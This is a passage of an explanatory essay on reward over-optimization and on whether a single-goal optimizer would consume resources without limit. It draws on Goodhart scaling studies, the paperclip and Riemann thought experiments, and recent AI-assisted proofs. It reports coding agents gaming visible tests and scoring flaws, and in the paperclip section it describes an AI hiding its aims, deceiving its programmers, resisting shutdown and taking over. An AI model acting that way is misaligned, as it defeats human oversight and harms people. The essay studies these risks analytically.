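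Larger proxy models and more data led to better gold scores, but a larger language model didn't over-optimize more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the base policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The harm depended on how far optimization had moved the model from the base policy. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although the team warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

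Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. More optimization helps only while the data can support it, and the data run out quickly. By this formula, doubling a gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion. The formula describes the height of the peak, so it doesn't predict how far the true score falls afterwards.

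### Sudden failures

The decline in those experiments was smooth, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can also be abrupt. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, but also by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations.

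In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge from a slip road, which slowed the highway a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road. The cars on the highway then kept their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

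In two of the five cases, the proxy simply left something out. The COVID proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy omitted the economic cost of treatment. But a faulty proxy wasn't always harmful. In the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting generally got better at the real game too, because surviving took them past checkpoints worth points.

More recent work with language models has found a similar threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in a coding environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited flaws in its scoring 8% of the time, while three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so 45 to 50% of the time.

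### Rare but enormous errors

Regularization is meant to prevent such failures by keeping a model close to its base policy. Its success depends partly on how large the proxy's errors get. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose training leads a model to produce, once in 10,000 tries, an answer scored a million points too high. This raises the average score by 100 points. If the base model would have produced such an answer once in a trillion tries, the change adds only about 0.002 nats of KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By comparison, picking the best of 60,000 answers adds about 10 nats. With a light-tailed error, the base model's chance of producing the answer might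 be as low as e^(−1,000,000), and the same change would then add about 100 nats.

A model can therefore earn an enormous proxy score while barely moving from its base policy, and be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but it is much milder than what Marklund and colleagues mean by catastrophe, because people end up roughly where they began. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared to have light tails.

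Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, produced the failure in training. They stretched a proxy's scores so that extreme values became much larger, without changing the ranking of the answers. When they trained with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed. The rating stayed much steadier with a penalty based on *Rényi divergence*, which increases more when a rare answer becomes much more common. The same difference appeared in a less artificial test, in which a model learned to find nonsensical strings that a reward model scored highly.

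Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of the true value, and they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) describes a case where large errors occur with low true values. In that case, optimizing the measure drives the true value to zero, and a lighter tail makes this happen faster.

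Competition for resources creates this kind of link, since the factory could gain water only by taking it from the town. No error in that example could be enormous because there were only 100 units to take, but taking them all still left people worse off.

### Models that are better at the real task

A stronger system may also be better at what people actually want. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the more capable ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

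Extra search helped less. When the agents had more steps to improve their programs, the gap remained, and the worst cases often became worse. The gap also tended to be larger in bigger projects. One agent passed its visible tests with a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized inputs.

So ability and optimization pressure can have opposite effects, and comparisons between models often mix them up. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that a DeepSeek model trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for a sibling model, but all their training after the initial stage differed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from different models' rates.

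### Finding the peak

If some optimization helps but too much does harm, a developer needs to know where to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization.

Gao and colleagues' successful forecast is a partial counterexample, but they had a gold score to fit their formula to. A distance that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training without regularization towards a base policy. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at KL divergences similar to those that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models had reached without immediate collapse.

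Developers can watch for the peak if they have a separate measure of what they want. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model through 476 steps of reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Training continued anyway, and on a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

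## What happens in the paperclip story if the machine never seeks power?

The systems in those experiments could do only limited damage because they controlled little more than the text they wrote or the cars in a simulation. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a machine with a faulty objective and no such limit. In most versions, the machine uses up the Earth and defeats the people who try to stop it. The argument about runaway consumption doesn't depend on that conflict.

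### Where the story comes from

The usual source for the paperclip story is Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom introduces paperclips to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Later he uses the same example to describe an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

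Bostrom doesn't say whether the factories depend on the resistance, but he thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would be powerful enough to kill other agents, change their minds or block their attempts to interfere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used paperclips in a message to a mailing list on 11 March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, an online discussion of the example, includes the message. The edit history of the wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* shows that its editors once credited the example to conversations between the two men and later to Yudkowsky's message.

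Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about the story's lesson. Bostrom's programmers give the machine the wrong goal, which researchers call an *outer alignment failure*. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky meant to illustrate an *inner alignment failure*, in which people give a system one goal but its internal processes converge on another that looks arbitrary to those people. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he says that people probably didn't build the paperclip goal on purpose. He compares AI training to natural selection, which favoured humans who spread their genes but produced humans with hundreds of smaller goals, none of them to spread as many genes as possible.

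The wiki's newer name, "squiggle maximizer", reflects this account. The machine fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes that nobody asked it to make. They are far smaller than steel paperclips, but their size doesn't reduce consumption, because the machine can use any matter it saves to make more.

The four premises of the runaway argument apply to whatever goal the machine ends up with, whether the failure is outer or inner. The difference matters more for preventing the disaster, because people who read the objective may notice what it omits if the failure is outer, but an inner failure may leave the machine pursuing something else even though the written objective looks fine.

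Many people wonder why a clever machine would do something so pointless. Yudkowsky (2004) debated this with Keith Henson in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Henson suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for and start making magnetic media instead. In the MIRI conversation, Yudkowsky answers with an imaginary visitor who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips without coming to value them, and they would still harvest food and do research because both would help them make more. He argues that a machine could be just as competent while wanting paperclips for their own sake. The general claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal is called the *orthogonality thesis*.

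### Infrastructure profusion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the consumption part of the story *infrastructure profusion*. Pablo's wiki entry *Infrastructure profusion* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, sacrificing humanity's long-term potential.

The term "infrastructure profusion" emphasizes the means of production. A machine with the goal of making paperclips also needs mines, power stations, computers and rockets, and these may take up far more of the world than the paperclips do. This can happen even when the goal is tiny. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, counts the agent that endlessly checks a handful of paperclips as an example. A target of exactly one million paperclips would create the same problem.

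Bostrom's wider argument relies on the machine taking power. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he has in mind an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" over all other intelligences. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, includes the premise that the machine could take control of any resources on Earth, including humans. In the takeover scenario that *Superintelligence 8* summarizes, the machine may kill humans at the outset to remove opposition. Because nobody can stop the machine once it has taken control, Bostrom's scenario can't show that a machine could consume as much while people were still able to stop it.

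### Conquest or side effect

In the *conquest reading*, the paperclip machine works out that more steel, energy and land would mean more paperclips. It then foresees that people will object when it takes too much and may switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips. So it hides its aims while it is weak, waits until it can disable any opposition, and then takes the resources.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces a statement by Yudkowsky that combines this plan with a simpler motive. People consist of atoms the machine could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips, even though it doesn't hate them. The machine would also try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and would hide its real goal until it was nearly certain of victory. Caplan accepts this part of the argument but rejects Yudkowsky's further claim that AI could plausibly gain abilities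 very quickly.

In the *side-effect reading*, an office-supplies company gives its purchasing software access to both its bank account and its contracts with steel mills and its electricity supplier, and tells the software to make as many paperclips as possible. The software orders wire, sells paperclips and spends the income on more wire. It signs long-term contracts for electricity and leases farmland for new factories. Builders can't get steel, and the new factories heat the river and fill old quarries with waste. The software keeps ordering because its objective doesn't include the builders or the river.

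Suppose the local power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts and everyone else uses 700. The software buys the spare 300, which does little harm. Then it outbids other customers for another 200, leaving 500 for the homes and hospitals that needed 700. Every seller agreed to the sale, and the software had no plan involving the hospitals.

The two readings ask for quite different abilities:

| What the machine needs | Conquest reading | Side-effect reading |
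|---|---|---|
| Planning | A long plan that includes hiding, waiting and disabling opponents | A series of purchases, each of which increases output |
| Knowledge | A good understanding of its operators, its off switch and how people will react | Prices, suppliers and production methods |
| Access | Powers that nobody gave it, such as control of weapons or other people's computers | Accounts, contracts and machinery that people gave it, and enough money to keep buying |

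The side-effect reading requires less in most respects, but the software needs a lot of money because it has to buy its steel, while a machine that had seized power could take it. The world will buy only so many paperclips, and the price of steel rises as the software buys more. To keep going, the software must find other profitable businesses or an owner willing to cover the losses.

The software also depends on miners, drivers and electricians. Like the factory that left its workers enough water, it has a reason to look after them only as long as it needs them.

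### What the formal model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to proving the side-effect reading. The agent in their model strips a region out of indifference to it, without hostility towards anyone there. But their theorems depend on particular assumptions about the resources this takes and who can prevent it.

At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses one action in each. An action changes the state of its region and may use up resources or produce new ones. A course of action in one region is a *cheap lunch* if it produces new resources without ever losing any that the agent puts in. It is a *free lunch* if it needs no resources to start.

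If the agent is indifferent to a region and can take resources from it without using any, at least one of its best strategies does so. This is a weak result, because another equally good strategy may leave the region alone. For example, an agent with no use for more steel gains nothing by taking it. Under the stronger theorem, every best strategy takes something from the region, but this theorem applies only to resources that would improve the agent's score elsewhere.

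Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent with access to the asteroid belt would still strip the Earth, unless doing so used up more resources than it yielded. They are answering critics who say such a machine would ignore the Earth because space contains so much energy and matter. Their conclusion follows easily in their model, where the agent acts in every region at every step, so working on the Earth doesn't distract it from the asteroids. Delay doesn't lower its score either, because only the final state counts. A real machine with limited attention might have to choose between the Earth and the asteroids.

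It also doesn't help people much if the agent cares about their region for reasons of its own. In the toy world of bits, an agent that gives the region some weight ends up either burning or setting to 1 every bit there, with at most one exception. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that burns a bit that is already 1 in a low-weight region to create a 1 in a region with more weight. If a spare 0 is available in a third region, though, the agent may burn that instead and leave the 1 intact, because it loses less by burning the 0.

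The largest gap is the treatment of opposition. The rules for a region can include its inhabitants' reactions, which the agent can predict perfectly. But regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. People can destroy the mining machines the agent sends into their region, but they can't reach its factories elsewhere, freeze its accounts or switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say one could add a rule under which the agent loses all its useful actions, but they consider this ad hoc.

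The theorem doesn't cover cases where people resist, even locally. If people destroy one machine, the agent has lost a resource it put in, and its course of action no longer counts as a "cheap lunch". It might still be well worth the loss, but the theorem doesn't establish that. When Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to the Earth, they add in words the missing assumption that people can't defend the resources. They expect the machine to cooperate as long as it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, and to strip the biosphere if it can do so without people being able to prevent it.

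### Why people would step in

The side-effect reading has a serious problem, because people would notice and try to stop the software long before it had bought all the steel and power on Earth. In the MIRI conversation, Harris recalls the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson saying on Harris's podcast that he would unplug or shoot an AI that started making too many paperclips. The disaster would then end unless the machine resisted, in which case it would be a conquest rather than a side effect.

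Yudkowsky replies that Tyson should imagine being the prisoner, and cleverer than the person with the gun. A clever prisoner would persuade its guards that it was friendly rather than threaten them. Yudkowsky supports this with two role-playing games in which he played an AI confined to a computer and talked a volunteer into letting him out. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so the games show that persuasion can work on two people, but not how it works or how often. His reply defends only the conquest reading, because a machine that deceives people into leaving it running is seeking control over its own shutdown.

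An optimizer that understands its situation has a reason to resist being turned off, since it expects to make fewer paperclips if it is off. The side-effect reading therefore requires an oddly uneven machine, which is good enough at business to buy up much of the world's steel but never takes into account that people might turn it off. Narrow software can be like this. A delivery planner, for example, has no model of the dispatcher's off switch. But a global business has to anticipate strikes, lawsuits and export bans, and software that can predict a government ban on steel exports can probably predict a government ban on itself.

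The machine might choose not to resist. *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column first published on the economics site VoxEU in June 2018, argues that a paperclip AI could resist only by creating another AI capable of acquiring power, and that it would hold back because the second AI could gain power over its creator as well as over humans. This argument holds if the ability to acquire power has to come in a separate system that its creator can't control. A machine that could acquire the ability itself would not face this risk.

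A machine could also adjust to human limits without understanding them. If managers always cancel orders above 1,000 tonnes, software that learns from past orders may start placing several orders of 900 tonnes each. It can do this without any goal of resisting the managers or avoiding being switched off. Splitting orders gets around a limit on single purchases, but not a limit on the monthly total.

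### If people step in too late

Defenders of the side-effect reading can reply that people may not intervene in time, for example because the harm grows too fast. The software might be using 1% of some vital resource when people first notice, with its use doubling every month. If they need three months to stop it, its use will reach 8%. If they need seven, the resource will run out first, because seven doublings would bring its use to 128%. If its use doubled every year instead, it would reach only about 1.5% after seven months.

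People can be slow to react. Yudkowsky cites psychology experiments in which smoke came under the door of a room with three people in it, and someone reacted only about a third of the time. Each person looked at the others, saw them trying to appear calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. He uses this to explain why people may ignore warnings about AI. The experiments are weaker evidence about how people would respond to shortages, because a family without heating has a reason to complain whatever the neighbours are doing.

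Speed matters most if the damage is permanent. One reader of Caplan's post, a programmer, had repaired many bugs that corrupted files and hard drives, always by restarting the machine and restoring a backup. The world has no backup, so switching the software off would not bring back a species or an aquifer it had already destroyed. A local disaster is therefore easy to imagine, but consuming the whole planet before anyone could respond would take much faster growth than steelworks and power contracts allow. Whether such growth is possible would depend on physical limits on speed.

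A more convincing reply is that people may have delegated so much authority that they can't easily take it back. Suppose the same software also buys a city's food and medicine. If officials closed its accounts, the city might run short of both within days. The company's shareholders may also like the profits and pay lawyers to defend its contracts. People would then be protecting the software from shutdown, even though it never sought protection.

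Another scenario on the Alignment Forum is set in a highly automated society, where an AI of fairly ordinary intelligence might take over using some narrow trick. Delegating decisions to software could by itself cause years of serious harm without a takeover. But the software's protection would weaken as the harm grew, because shareholders also need food and electricity, and lawyers can't defend a contract that the government has cancelled. The harm could reach the scale of Bostrom's story only if people had lost any workable way to withdraw the software's authority, or had kept choosing its services until it was too late to recover.

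The damage might also be spread too thinly for anyone to identify the cause. If every town on a river lost 1% of its water, the total could be enormous, but each town might blame the weather. Failing to find the cause is most dangerous when the harm builds up out of sight. Factory waste could seep into groundwater for twenty years before it reached an unsafe level, and closing the factories then wouldn't clean the wells.

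The consumption itself is much harder to hide. Anyone who buys half the world's steel leaves invoices with every steelmaker, and prices rise long before the steel runs out. Five thousand machines at different companies could take the same half less obviously, because each would take only 0.01% of the supply. But builders would still notice that they couldn't get steel, and a government could ration it without finding out which machines were responsible.

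## Could a purely intellectual goal consume a planet's resources?

Unlike a paperclip, a mathematical proof contains no material, but an AI could still use physical resources to search for one. In a thought experiment called the *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns the solar system into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and kills everyone in the process.

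The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that knowing these points helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI proved it. The proof did not consume the solar system's resources, so there is now a real case to compare with the thought experiment in which an AI uses them all to prove the hypothesis.

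### Where the idea comes from

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the idea that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The attribution is plausible but hard to verify. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, Minsky warned that a slight accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours, but his examples there came from science fiction, including the computer HAL.

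*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the AI has a broad goal of helping people, and proving the hypothesis is one step towards it. The AI doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that converting the solar system would defeat the broader goal and probably kill the person who asked for the proof. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to putting your shoes on before your socks.

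He doesn't think this version is very likely. An AI could add up how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and examine the plan more carefully if the number was large. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system should also be clever enough to notice that people would object. And if AIs were prone to this kind of mistake, developers would see many smaller examples in the laboratory first.

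In the second version, programmers make the proof the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky writes that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", because the goal leaves out the reasons for wanting a proof. People need to be alive to learn the answer, and they don't want it enough to kill six billion people. But he adds that subtler forms of the same mistake were common among people who hoped to control AIs by giving them fixed orders.

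Greater intelligence helps only if the AI already cares about people and has overlooked something. A more intelligent AI that didn't care about people would understand their objections and still give them no weight.

### Why a proof needs power stations

An AI looking for a proof has the same reason to acquire computers as Omohundro's chess robot does, and computers need chips, electricity, cooling and land. Mathematics is an especially clear example because the work requires almost nothing except computing.

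More computers may not be worth the effort of getting them, though. An AI that spent a century taking a planet apart might have found the proof in the first year with an ordinary data centre. Also, if each step of a proof depends on the one before, a million computers may not finish it much sooner than a thousand would.

A purely intellectual goal creates a demand for physical resources. The size of that demand depends on how quickly extra computing stops helping and how heavily the objective penalizes it.

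### How much computing is worth buying?

Suppose a proof is worth 1 and the optimizer must choose an amount of computing, *C*, in advance. The chance of failure is e^(−C/C₀), where *C₀* measures the difficulty of the problem. Each additional *C₀* of computing divides the chance of failure by about 2.7. If the objective charges λ for each unit, the optimizer maximizes

1 − e^(−C/C₀) − λC

The next unit of computing raises the chance of success by (1/C₀)e^(−C/C₀). The optimizer should keep buying until this gain has fallen to λ, which happens at

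C = C₀ ln(1/(λC₀))

The quantity λC₀ is the penalty for using C₀ units of computing, as a fraction of the proof's value. If it is 0.1, the best budget is 2.3 C₀, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. If it is one in a million, the best budget is about 14 C₀, and the chance of failure is one in a million. If λ is zero, there is no best budget, because more computing always slightly raises the chance of success. If λC₀ is 1 or more, the best budget is zero.

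This calculation assumes that the optimizer knows how hard the problem is, but nobody knew how hard the Riemann hypothesis was. Williams mentions that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before the proof arrived.

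When the difficulty is very uncertain, the chance of failure falls more slowly, because a problem that has already survived a lot of searching is probably one of the hard ones. One formula for this is 1/(1 + C/C₀). The best budget is then

C = C₀(1/√(λC₀) − 1)

When λC₀ is 0.1, this is 2.2 C₀, about the same as before. When λC₀ is one in a million, it is about 1,000 C₀ instead of 14 C₀.

In money, suppose the proof is worth $1 million, the prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for it, and *C₀* of computing really costs $100,000. The best budget depends on how much of that cost the objective includes:

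| Charge in the objective for $100,000 of computing | Best budget if the difficulty is known | Best budget if the difficulty is very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $230,000 | $220,000 |
| $1 | $1.4 million | $100 million |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

Even a tiny penalty on resource use limits a resource budget that would otherwise be unlimited. If the problem's difficulty is known, setting the penalty 100,000 times too low makes the optimizer use only six times as many resources as it should. If the difficulty is uncertain, the same error increases the budget about 460-fold.

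An optimizer whose objective subtracts the full value of the resources it uses never commits more than the proof is worth. In the first model its budget is at most 37% of the proof's value, however hard the problem is, and in the second at most 25%. The Earth is worth more than a proof, so an objective that fully accounted for the Earth's value would rule out the catastrophe. The difficulty is choosing what to subtract. If the objective includes the electricity bill but not damage to the river that cools the computers, the optimizer will economize on electricity but may still overheat the river.

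### Paying as it goes

In practice, a search can stop as soon as it succeeds, so an optimizer doesn't have to commit its whole budget at the start. This lowers typical resource use but makes the worst case much worse.

In the uncertain problem with the $1 charge, an optimizer that buys computing a little at a time has a 50% chance of finishing within the first $100,000, and its average bill is about $1.4 million. But it gives up only when the chance that the next unit of computing will succeed no longer justifies the charge, which happens at almost a million times C₀, or about $100 billion. About one search in a thousand would cost more than $100 million.

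Most of these searches would look reasonable, and someone who had watched a hundred of them might conclude that the optimizer used resources sparingly. If the objective's penalty for using resources is too low, this becomes apparent only when a problem is very hard. If the problem has no solution and the objective has no such penalty, the search never ends.

### Questions without a last answer

The Riemann hypothesis is a finite question, since one correct proof settles it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls such an aim a "once-off goal", meaning no later event can undo it. After achieving it, an AI with no other goals has no reason to prefer one action to another, or even to continue existing. He suggests it might become inactive, act at random, or carry on with some leftover step of its plan. For an AI that had been building computers to find the proof, the leftover step might be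 building more computers.

Computing the digits of pi has no such end. If each new digit earns one point and computing it incurs a penalty of half a point, the optimizer gains half a point from every digit and should compute as many as it can. A small penalty limited the search for a proof because each extra unit of computing added less than the one before. It would not limit how many digits the optimizer computes unless the penalty for a digit eventually exceeded the digit's value.

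The Riemann hypothesis also has an endless version. A computer can check the relevant zeros of the function up to some height, then keep going higher, instead of proving the hypothesis for all of them. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon describes a project that verified the hypothesis up to a height of 100 million in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The result was 240 million lines long and took over 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer.

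The complete proof appeared a week later and covered every height. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took under four minutes on 64. An optimizer can therefore confirm with very little computation that it has found such a proof, although one that maximized its certainty could keep rechecking. This makes mathematics an unusually favourable case, because few goals in business or politics have such a quick test of whether they have been achieved.

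### The Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

In his announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he chose the approach and combined two ideas in a simplified setting. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October, with a related result from the rival company OpenAI, to 16 November, so the main advances took about six weeks.

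Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the Riemann proof took. The output includes 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions for a much smaller mathematical project, and guesses from the size of this output and the short time it took that the Riemann proof used at least 1,000 times as much computing.

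*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude, in another project, took 11 days to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. This is a rough comparison for how long a proof might take, because translating an existing proof leaves out the most uncertain part of the work, which is finding one.

The Riemann proof also shows that even a purely intellectual objective can be incomplete. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute won't award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof, because its rules require more than a computer's verification. The goal "find a proof that Lean accepts" omits that understanding. It is also much harder to know when to stop making a proof clearer than when to stop looking for a valid one.

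### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI gave much better figures for a proof it published in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI agents proved that it can.

The company launched the effort on 1 September. It tried all the open Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Institute offers $1 million each, and a few others. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the answer into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

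The agents produced about 130 billion *tokens* (the units of text that language models read and write, and that companies charge for) while working on Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems. OpenAI's post gives no cost, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. This is only a rough check on the executives' figure, because the company used a stronger internal model whose running costs it hasn't published.

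These sums are several times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim. The spending could still make sense because the proof was worth more than the prize to the company, which wanted to test its new model and had reason to value the publicity.

The run also shows how hard it is to predict a problem's difficulty. A related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, it would have taken 880,000 agent-hours. The true figure is probably lower because many agents joined later, but it is still far higher than the figure for Euler.

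### Who decided when to stop?

OpenAI's staff decided how much computing to use, whereas in the thought experiment the AI decides. The staff chose the problems and divided the agents into groups. After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI isolated and monitored them, which gave them little opportunity to acquire more computers.

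The staff reasoned much like the optimizer in the formula, putting more computing where it seemed most likely to produce a proof. But they also had a company to run and other uses for the same computers, so using more computing always meant giving up something significant. Their decisions support the claim that an intellectual goal creates demand for physical resources, and that this demand can grow quickly when success looks likely. They provide no evidence about how much an AI would take if its objective included no penalty for using resources and nobody else controlled the supply.

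An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is closer to the original thought experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude responded when asked to resolve the hypothesis. Claude couldn't resolve it, but it improved a related result, offered to write that up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is reassuring about how one model responded to the request in the thought experiment. But Claude is a language model trained to be helpful in many ways, and the catastrophe requires an optimizer whose only goal is the proof.

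Yudkowsky found the November proof alarming for a different reason. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If he is right, a system that can produce such a proof may also be able to find resources that nobody meant to give it. Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Neither view is about whether such a system's objective would have a stopping point.

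The modest amount of computing used for these two proofs doesn't settle the question either. An optimizer that bought computing a little at a time, with an objective that didn't penalize using it, could have used just as little by stopping when it had each proof. Its lack of restraint would show on a problem it kept failing to solve. When OpenAI's agents kept failing to solve a problem, the staff moved them to something else.

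## Do diminishing returns, discounting or short horizons make an optimizer stop?

OpenAI's staff moved their agents away from stubborn problems because they had other uses for the computers. An optimizer with a single goal has no other uses for them, but its objective could still limit its consumption. Each extra unit of a resource might add less value than the one before, and later results might count for less than earlier ones or stop counting after a certain date. Most human goals work like this, and it seems natural to expect that an AI's goals would too.

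### Worth less, but still worth having

Suppose R units of a resource are worth ln(R), the natural logarithm of R. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds about 0.69, while the millionth unit adds about a millionth. The marginal value is 1/R, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If the objective doesn't penalize taking more of the resource, the optimizer takes every unit within reach, as the factory did with the town's water.

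With a price of p per unit, the optimizer maximizes

ln(R) − pR

and stops when the value of the next unit has fallen to the price, which happens at

R = 1/p

How quickly returns diminish determines how much an error in the penalty on resource use matters. If an optimizer values R units of resources at ln(R), a penalty of 0.01 per unit stops it at 100 units, and a penalty of 0.000001 stops it at a million. A penalty 100 times too low therefore leads to 100 times too much consumption. The same error increases consumption much less when the value levels off towards a maximum, as the chance of finding a proof of known difficulty does.

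Market prices don't automatically make an optimizer stop. A company that pays $5 for wire gives up whatever else the $5 could have bought, but an optimizer that values only paperclips gives up nothing it values, so it can keep buying until the money runs out. If it had a second goal, it would have another use for the money, but it would still spend all of it.

People have many goals, and some of them, such as keeping a forest wild, conflict with using everything up. An optimizer has this kind of restraint only if one of its own goals also conflicts with consumption.

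### Turning down a long shot

Diminishing returns have a much stronger effect on an agent's willingness to gamble. Suppose an agent with 1 unit can take a bet that leaves it with 1,000,000 units with probability q and 0.01 units otherwise.

If value is linear, the agent accepts when

q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0.01 > 1

which is true for any q above about one in a million. If value is logarithmic, its present holding is worth 0, winning is worth 13.8 and losing is worth −4.6. It accepts when

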